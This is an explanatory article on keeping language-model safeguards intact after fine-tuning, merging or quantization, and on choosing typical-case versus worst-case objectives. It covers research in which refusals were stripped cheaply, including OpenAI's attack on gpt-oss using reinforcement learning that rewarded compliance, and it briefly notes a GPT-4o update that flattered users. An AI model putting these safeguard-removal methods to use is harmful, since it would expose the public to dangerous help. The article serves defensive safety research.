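# Designing Safety Training When Future Adaptations of the Model Are Unknown

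## Why safety training can fail after a model is adapted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, and picks up grammar, facts, programming and some dangerous material along the way. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harm.

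The most common form of safety training is refusal training. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and often follows this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes answers that people rate highly more likely. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) traces the refusal behaviour of current models to these two procedures. The model learns to decline but keeps the underlying knowledge, so it could still explain how to make a poison. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer trains the model to do badly on a hazardous subject while keeping its performance steady elsewhere, so that even a compliant answer contains little of use. A safeguard is any trained-in property meant to prevent harm, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this second kind "ignorance-based" in *TAMPERBENCH*, a toolkit for testing how well models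 resist modification.

Safety training can begin in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models that learned to reflect on the safety of a text only in post-training with models that also learned it in pretraining. As later fine-tuning used more compute, the first group quickly lost the behaviour, while the second kept it better. Most released models are trained like the first group, and most of those are modified after release.

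### How a model changes after release

An adaptation is any change anyone makes to a model's weights after its safety training. Prompts and retrieved documents do not count because they do not change the weights.

Fine-tuning, the most familiar adaptation, is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts uᵢ with target answers aᵢ. Training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes those answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ) over the examples. This objective has no term for safety. Fine-tuning is benign when the data are harmless and the person training the model doesn't want to weaken its safety, and malicious when the aim is to remove safeguards or add a dangerous capability.

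Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W directly, while LoRA computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has a low rank r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters and still greatly improve performance on the task.

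Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction training on raw text from a new field or language, such as court judgments, and usually uses far more data than fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of target answers. When the rewards are verifiable, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of harmful responses rose by about 25 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data but did not rise, on average, after this kind of reinforcement learning. The paper also proves that the safety rate stays constant at the optimum if task success is statistically independent of safety among the model's possible responses. The average slightly overstates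 the method's advantage, because several of the reinforcement-learning runs started from models with weak safeguards. A closer comparison starts from one 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. On the largest of five test sets, its rate of harmful responses rose from 10% to 16% after reinforcement learning, and to 28% and 50% in two supervised versions. The supervised versions also used different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

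Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no training. Hobbyists use it to combine models' skills. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can also use it for safety, by blending in a model trained on human preferences. But merging can also weaken a safeguard. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions, scores on a test of toxic output fell towards the pretrained level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the pretrained model. That holds for attackers, but someone who deploys the merged model may be relying on refusals that the merge may have weakened.

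Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. People who quantize a model rarely think of it as affecting safety. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format on six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Seven of the eleven checkpoints in two popular 4-bit formats kept their output quality within two points of the original, or improved on it, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. One milder format, at roughly five bits per weight, never shifted the judged refusal rate by more than three points. Quantization can therefore leave refusals nearly unchanged or greatly reduce them, depending on a format that the original developer does not choose.

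### The developer's problem in symbols

Let θ stand for the weights that the developer releases, and let c stand for an adaptation: the dataset, the method and settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The adapted model has weights Adapt(θ, c). If S(θ) measures the safety of a model with weights θ, the developer can observe S(θ) before release, but the public meets a model whose safety is

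S(Adapt(θ, c)).

The developer must fix the weights θ before someone else chooses the adaptation c. That adaptation may consist of several steps. For example, a company fine-tunes the model, a second user merges the result with another model, and a third quantizes the merged model to run on a laptop. Because c is unknown during training, the developer must also choose whether to optimise for the likely adaptations or the worst ones.

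In practice, S usually comes from testing the model on a set H of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model answers, as judged nowadays by another language model. S can be defined as one minus this rate, so a lower rate means a safer model.

Ordinary safety evaluation estimates S(θ), the model's safety before adaptation. That would be enough if S(Adapt(θ, c)) stayed close to S(θ) for the adaptations people actually make. Until 2023, many developers could reasonably assume that it did if the adaptation data were harmless.

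### The discovery that harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid interface, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

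Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The study's malicious fine-tuning results drew most of the attention, but its benign results matter more for a developer trying to foresee ordinary use. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. On Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. On Dolly, the rates reached 23.9% and 12.1%. Training Llama-2 to answer questions about images raised its rate from zero to 18.8%.

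Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, or training only on helpful answers may weaken its tendency to refuse. For Llama-2, the damage was generally worse with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta's official recipe recommended.

Later experiments extended the finding beyond general instructions. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates in Llama-2 and Mistral models after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment labels for film reviews, or code.

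### What 100 and 5,000 ordinary examples do

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the effect on newer models and varied the amount of data. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: as released, and with extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, for five passes over the data. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over two runs.

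| Model and safety training | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1, +256 refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1, +10,000 refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, +256 refusals | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
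| Qwen2.5, +10,000 refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

With full fine-tuning, 100 harmless examples are enough to reduce refusals in every version. At the batch size Guo and colleagues used, this takes 25 weight updates. The table also shows that S(θ) is a poor guide to S(Adapt(θ, c)). Before fine-tuning, the Llama model with 256 extra refusals looked safer than the released one, at 0% against 6.2%, but it was less safe afterward. The two versions with extra refusal training were both at 0% before fine-tuning and 26 points apart after training on the same 100 examples.

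The full fine-tuning figures need some care, though, because the training also damaged the models' general abilities. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate that Qi and colleagues had classed as aggressive for Llama-2. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, the released Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Few customers would deploy such a model. This kind of damage can also distort safety scores. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA on multiple-choice questions, some models began answering every question with a single letter, including the safety questions, and the automatic judge marked many of those answers as unsafe. This problem is less likely after fine-tuning on Alpaca, where the answers are ordinary prose.

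The training in the LoRA columns is closer to what a customer would do. After 100 examples, the released models were about as safe as before, or slightly safer. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar result for the same Llama model. LoRA training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples left its average harmfulness at 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.01 before, although harmless data that the model at first tends to refuse did much more damage. But after 5,000 examples, the released Llama answered 44.8% of harmful requests and had lost only three points on MMLU, so a customer who checked only capability would have seen little wrong.

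Hossain and colleagues addressed the worry about broken models by searching for the training settings that produced the most harmful outcome, accepting only those that lowered a model's score on a harder version of MMLU by at most 10%. Benign fine-tuning, both full and with LoRA, still raised harmfulness. Because they searched for harmful settings, their results show what harmless data can do to a working model but give little evidence of how often it happens. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who chose their settings with task accuracy in mind, found a milder pattern. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes over the data and then declined, and two 8-billion-parameter models finished about where they had started.

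Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals, but the results show that it does not always do so. The outcome depends on the method, the amount of data and the settings, all of which are part of c.

Guo and colleagues also found the damage easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and fifty did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, starting the model's reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning apparently leaves the model able to detect harmful requests but disrupts the last step from detection to refusal. These repairs only help if someone is in a position to make them.

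### Three points at which a defence can act

A defence can act before release, during fine-tuning or after fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around these three phases, and Hossain and colleagues sort defences in much the same way.

Developers can change safety training before release so that the safeguard better withstands later changes to the model. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the starting weights based on its effects. *Antibody* (2026) notes that intervening at this stage is economical because the developer does the work only once, however many people fine-tune the model later.

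During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can screen the data, add safety examples or restrict the updates. Screening is limited because even harmless data can weaken safety, and in 2023 OpenAI's own filter let through all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. Adding safety examples helped them more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca gave a harmfulness rate of 31.8%, which fell to 19.7% when they mixed in 500 safety examples but was still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. *ASCENT* (2026) restricts the updates. It treats safety as a function S(θ) of the weights and estimates the effect of each proposed update from the slope of that function, S(θ + Δθ) ≈ S(θ) + ∇S(θ)·Δθ. It then looks for an update close to the one the task calls for that reduces safety less. The calculation needs Δθ, so it can't be done until someone starts fine-tuning.

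After fine-tuning, developers can test the adapted model and, if it fails, withhold or repair it. Guo and colleagues' repair uses ten safety examples. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that needs no further training. The method finds the internal direction associated with refusal in the original model and writes it back into the fine-tuned model's weights.

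A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service can apply defences at all three stages, because every adaptation runs on its own machines. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control. Anyone can then copy the model, train it on private hardware and pass on the result, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists. A conscientious user can still add safety examples or repair the model afterwards, but the developer cannot make anyone do so, and an attacker has good reason not to. Hossain and colleagues therefore concentrate on defences applied before release, since only those are built into the weights that users download.

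In experiments by Li and colleagues, defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), there is also not yet a reliable way to certify that an aligned model will stay aligned after merging, quantization or local fine-tuning.

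## Choosing between typical-case and worst-case protection

Nobody can yet guarantee that a safeguard will survive every change to a model's weights, so a developer has to decide which failures matter most. Safety training that holds up well for thousands of ordinary customers may do little to stop one determined attacker, and slowing the attacker may leave those customers somewhat less safe. To compare two designs, the developer needs a single number to minimise, and several choices are reasonable.

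### Four objectives

Let L(θ, c) be the loss of safety after adaptation c. The simplest choice is L(θ, c) = 1 − S(Adapt(θ, c)), the attack success rate of the adapted model. Let p(c) be the adaptation distribution, the probability the developer assigns to each possible adaptation.

Expected loss is the average of L over this distribution:

Mean(θ) = Σ p(c) · L(θ, c)

The typical-case objective is to minimise the expected badness of the model's behaviour after adaptation. To calculate this, we score the behaviour after each kind of adaptation from 0 (safe) to 1 (worst), multiply each score by the probability of that adaptation, and add up the results. Common adaptations dominate the sum. A kind of adaptation with a probability of 1% can add at most 0.01, however badly the model behaves afterwards.

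Harm-weighted expected loss corrects for this by multiplying each term by h(c), an estimate of how much harm a failure would do after that adaptation:

Harm(θ) = Σ p(c) · h(c) · L(θ, c)

A failure in a model that someone has retrained to give advice on pathogens could kill people, so it should count far more than a failure in a shop's chatbot, which may lead to an offensive reply and a complaint.

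Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, leaves out the good outcomes and averages over the bad ones. The developer ranks adaptations from most to least damaging, goes down the list until their probabilities add up to a chosen share q, and averages the loss over that part:

Tail(θ, q) = minₜ [ t + (1/q) · Σ p(c) · max(L(θ, c) − t, 0) ]

Here t is a trial cut-off for the loss. The minimum occurs when t is the loss at the edge of the worst share q of cases, and the sum is then t plus the average amount by which losses in that share exceed t. With q = 1, the formula gives the expected loss again. As q shrinks, the result approaches the largest loss to which the developer assigns any probability.

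The worst-case objective does without probabilities:

Max(θ, B) = the largest L(θ, c) among all c with cost(c) ≤ B

B is the attacker's budget. The developer picks θ to make this maximum as small as possible, knowing that the attacker will choose c afterwards with access to the weights. TAR aims at this objective by training against simulated attackers. ResAlign simulates ordinary customisation, so it is closer to minimising the expected loss.

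### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to choose between two designs, A and B. All the numbers here are invented. The table gives the share of each kind of adaptation and the attack success rate after it. A careless adaptation might use harmless data but a learning rate that is far too high.

| Adaptation | Share | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 6% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 8% |
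| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 60% |

A's expected loss is 0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 3.6%. The malicious and careless cases together make up the worst 10%, so A's average loss over them is (0.01 × 90% + 0.09 × 10%) / 0.10 = 18%. The same calculations for B give the following comparison.

| Objective | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3.6% | 6.7% | A |
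| Expected loss, malicious failures counted 100 times | 92.7 points | 66.1 points | B |
| Mean over the worst 10% | 18% | 13.2% | B |
| Maximum | 90% | 60% | B |

B has the lower harm-weighted loss whenever a malicious failure counts more than 11.4 times as much as any other failure, so the factor of 100 could be much smaller without changing the result. B also has the lower tail average whenever the tail covers less than the worst 22% of adaptations. If all failures count equally, however, B has the lower expected loss only when malicious adaptations make up more than about 10% of the total.

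The tail average is sensitive to the calculation's assumption that all adaptations of one kind have the same effect. Suppose instead that ordinary adaptation of A destroys every refusal in 2% of models and leaves the other 98% untouched, and that the remaining figures also represent the share of models that lose every refusal. The expected losses don't change, but the worst 10% now includes every model that failed. The average loss in that group becomes 36% for A and 67% for B, so A is the better design. A developer who wants to use this objective needs results for individual adaptations, not just an average for each kind.

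B's 30-point lead on the maximum may also provide less protection than it appears to. An attacker whose model refuses four requests in ten can rephrase the refused ones and ask again. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 94% of the time.

### Ordinary users and attackers

The argument for using the expected loss is that most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a job, such as sorting invoices or answering in Welsh, and have no interest in its refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the spread and use of public weights are hard to track, so the exact share of benign adaptations is unknown. But if it is close to 90%, design B triples the failure rate for nearly everyone to inconvenience the few users who mean harm. Those failures mostly hurt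 the customers of businesses that fine-tuned in good faith.

Forecasts are also more reliable for ordinary users than for attackers. An attacker may study how the developer did its safety training and pick the data that will damage it most, which a company choosing a dataset of invoices does not do. If a developer hardens a model against LoRA, attackers can switch to full fine-tuning. p(c) for malicious adaptations therefore depends on θ, and a distribution estimated before release may be wrong afterward. This is the main argument for the maximum, which does not require estimating p(c).

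The 1% in the example can also mislead because it counts adaptations, not users. Once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, others only need to download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

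An error about the adaptation distribution does more harm when the weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, because copies will keep circulating whatever OpenAI does.

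Casper and colleagues argue that someone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. If they are right, a developer who sacrifices ordinary users' safety for better worst-case protection may only delay the removal of the safeguards.

The harm-weighted loss and the tail average are compromises, and each needs an input that the developer may not have. Harm weights require a judgement about how many offensive replies are as bad as one step towards a weapon, though in the example the developer only has to decide whether that number is above or below 11.4. The tail average avoids this judgement but depends on the probabilities of rare adaptations, which the developer knows least about. A third compromise is to minimise the expected loss among designs whose maximum loss stays below a limit. Only B would meet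 a limit of 70%, but both designs would meet a limit of 95%, and the developer would then choose A.

### What an attacker can afford

If the budget B is unlimited and every safeguard eventually fails, Max(θ, B) is close to 1 for every design and can't be used to choose between them. The worst-case objective is therefore useful only with a stated budget, and published budgets vary widely. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered hazardous text out of pretraining data, reports resistance to fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

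At the expensive end, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can spend more than a million dollars on computing. This attacker also has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialist data, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could would not need the released weights.

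A budget therefore has to cover data, skill and permitted methods as well as money. It should also allow for time, because public weights remain available while hardware gets cheaper and researchers publish better methods. An attack that costs a million dollars at release may cost much less a few years later.

The developer can also turn the objective round and ask for the cheapest attack that pushes the loss above some threshold τ:

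Break(θ, τ) = the smallest cost(c) for which L(θ, c) ≥ τ

A typical-case measure suits a defence meant only to make attacks harder, because two designs that can both be broken may take very different amounts of effort to break. In practice, nobody can compute typical-case or worst-case damage exactly. Testers try a limited number of attacks, and the most damaging one they find gives a lower bound on the worst case, so any claim of tamper resistance depends heavily on experiments comparing weak and strong attacks.

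### How the release channel and the harm change the choice

A company that hosts fine-tuning controls part of the attacker's budget because it can limit training steps and close accounts. Errors are also usually reversible. For most harms, expected loss with some weighting for severity is therefore a sensible objective.

Some customers are malicious, however. Several of the attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used companies' own fine-tuning services. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) places the risk of hosted fine-tuning between that of a prompt-only service and that of public weights. Users can do more damage with their own data and training loops than with prompts, but the provider can still monitor them, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. For the most dangerous subjects, a host should also consider the worst case that its own interface permits. This ranking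 of risks assumes that customers cannot download the adapted weights. If they can, the host loses those controls over every downloaded copy.

When the weights are public, the developer has none of these controls. If the model could help with a biological weapon, one success may be enough for disaster, so the appropriate objective is the worst case within a generous budget.

The argument for worst-case protection is weaker for milder harms, even when the weights are public, because someone who wants insulting text can write it without a model. It matters more if a company's customers receive insulting replies after a benign fine-tuning run, and the expected loss accounts for that failure. A developer might therefore use expected loss for toxic language and a worst-case objective for pathogens in the same model.

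The harm weight for a malicious failure also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If another open-weight model already gives the same dangerous help, removing the safeguards from a new one adds little danger. Developers call this added danger marginal risk and the total danger absolute risk. OpenAI relied heavily on marginal risk when it decided whether to publish gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

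Makers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a determined attacker would modify the model. Before gpt-oss was released in August 2025, they took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two models, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

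Their malicious fine-tuning had two parts. The first aimed to remove refusals by continuing reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. The second aimed to raise capability in the chosen field, using the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

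For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training material included public and internal biology datasets and laboratory protocols with errors for gpt-oss to find, which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted. They added these protocols because, in early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at debugging. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The model had a terminal, standard hacking tools and a web browser that blocked pages with solutions.

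Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards.

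The biology training made a large difference on many tests. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the attacked model beat an approximate expert baseline of 20%. The attacked model still scored below experts on debugging laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests, on which the attacked model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

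The attacked gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. When gpt-oss had neither the additional training nor a browser, at least one other open-weight model performed at or near its level on most of the tests.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as bad time management and clumsy tool use. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of sampling more answers, but none added more than four points. They extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to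 solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

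The evidence for that conclusion has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues attacked gpt-oss but tested its open-weight rivals without any malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. They may also have missed the most dangerous adaptation within the budget. Their datasets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. A rich attacker could try all of this. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for steps towards an attack.

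If developers judge releases only by marginal risk, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the best one already public, and a series of releases can reach a catastrophic level of risk without any single one looking unacceptable. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Their cybersecurity findings are also about models from mid-2025. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits without human guidance. An open-weight model that capable would need a new assessment.

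### What harm remains after the safeguards fail

OpenAI's experiment studied a different worst case from the one defined by Max(θ, B). Let K(θ) be a model's dangerous capability, measured on tasks such as planning an attack or debugging a protocol. Wallace and colleagues searched for the largest K(Adapt(θ, c)) within their budget. They expected the refusals to fail and wanted to know how much harm the model could do afterwards. Tamper resistance concerns the earlier question of how much effort it takes to make the safeguards fail.

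Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, use the term "safety gap" for a closely related quantity, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with intact safeguards and the same model after someone has removed them. They published a toolkit for estimating this gap and applied it to Llama-3 and Qwen models.

The gap is measured after the model's refusals have been removed, so a small gap does not show that the safeguards are durable. A weak model may lose every refusal after ten training examples and still have a small gap because it has no dangerous knowledge, while a powerful model may have a large gap even if removing its refusals costs a million dollars. The gpt-oss model lost almost all its refusals, but OpenAI still found the release acceptable because of what the model could and could not do without them.

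The choice of objective depends on both measurements. If little harm remains after the safeguards fail, the developer can reasonably train for ordinary users and minimise the expected loss. If a great deal remains, the developer should keep the weights private unless the safeguards withstand the stated budget. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open-weight models would reach the "High" level if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace. They thought safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as a method that stops users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

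Removing dangerous knowledge would improve both measurements, provided that the knowledge is really gone and is hard to restore. OpenAI tried a mild version of this, roughly halving the text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but it had no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction.

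### Staged release at Thinking Machines

A developer that chooses once between private and public weights has to make an irreversible decision when it knows the least. Staged release spreads that decision over time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and Thinking Machines has described a similar policy for its Inkling models.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in adaptation. It sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. It published the weights of the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on 15 July 2026 and those of the smaller Inkling-Small about two weeks later.

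Before these releases, the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and carried out a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the weapons and cybersecurity tests included versions of the model with suppressed refusals, to estimate what it could do without safeguards. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same approach for the smaller model. The company concluded that releasing either model would add no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This conclusion applies the marginal standard, which has the weakness that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out.

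The Inkling card also reports that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play, and it recommends that businesses add filters around the model. This is good advice for honest businesses, but it doesn't stop attackers, who will leave the filters out.

Thinking Machines explained its reasoning on 31 July, after both releases. A model might first go to a limited group through a service that only answers prompts, then to the public under monitoring, and finally out as open weights. Hosted fine-tuning adds a stage before open weights. Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems and lets approved researchers study how the model fails and how dangerous fine-tuning can make it. Monitored public use may reveal patterns of misuse that would be harder to stop later. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence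 supports, and it might never publish a given model's weights.

The policy lacks a rule for moving from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines lists this among its open questions, along with how to treat uncertainty, which changes in capability should halt progress, and how to measure whether society's defences are ready. Without such a rule, an outsider can't tell whether the company has followed its policy.

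The first model of the next generation shows how short a stage can be. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that customers could use and fine-tune the new model on Tinker, but could not download its weights or their adapted versions. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. A week may be enough to finish tests that are already under way, but it leaves little time to learn from customers' behaviour. Attackers also had a good reason to avoid the monitored service, since they could expect to have the weights on their own machines within days.

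## Gathering evidence about how a model will be adapted

Expected loss, harm-weighted loss and the tail average all depend on p(c), the probability of each adaptation, which a developer can only estimate from how people have adapted earlier models. The evidence comes from jobs on the developer's own fine-tuning service, summaries of chats, public model repositories, and what customers say about their work. Each source covers different people, and none covers attackers well.

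### Fine-tuning jobs on the developer's own service

A company that sells fine-tuning has the most detailed evidence. To start a job, a customer uploads a dataset, picks a base model, and sets or accepts the number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate. The job log holds almost everything that c stands for, but it doesn't include the customer's purpose, which the company has to infer from the data. This is easy if the dataset is two thousand complaints with polite replies, but may not be if it consists of codes and labels.

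Raw job counts are misleading in several ways. Customers often try a dozen learning rates and keep the best result, so one project can look like twelve adaptations. The company can correct for this by grouping jobs by customer and checking how much traffic each finished model receives. It should also record the jobs its filters reject, because a log of accepted jobs understates malicious demand. The methods in the log also depend on what the company sells. If the service offers only LoRA, every job will use LoRA, even if customers would have preferred another method.

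The log does not cover anyone who trains elsewhere, including firms that are not allowed to send their data to a supplier, hobbyists who merge and quantize models at home, and attackers who expect the company to be watching. Customers' training data are also confidential, and a contract may forbid staff to read them. To learn from such data, a company needs a way to summarise them without exposing anyone.

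### Chat telemetry and Clio

Anthropic built a system of this kind for chats, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. Clio uses language models to turn a large set of conversations into descriptions of common uses, so that no employee has to read the conversations themselves. It works in four main steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the topic or the task. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
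2. **Cluster.** A second model turns each short description into a list of numbers, placing similar descriptions close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups them. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
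4. **Audit.** Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio then arranges the surviving groups in a hierarchy, from broad headings down to thousands of narrow tasks. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. They also estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a sample of one million real conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%.

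Chat data is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. A person who asks a chatbot to debug some code has no need to retrain it, and companies tend to fine-tune for jobs that an ordinary chat handles badly, such as working with an in-house document format. The study also left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its API, who are the people most likely to adapt a model. The mix of requests varies even between chat services. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's traffic with two public collections of chats and found that coding was common in all three, but one collection had many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had more users testing what the model would refuse. If chats on one service are an uncertain guide to chats on another, they are an even weaker guide to fine-tuning jobs. A developer can use them to find subjects it has overlooked, but not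 to estimate how likely each kind of fine-tuning is.

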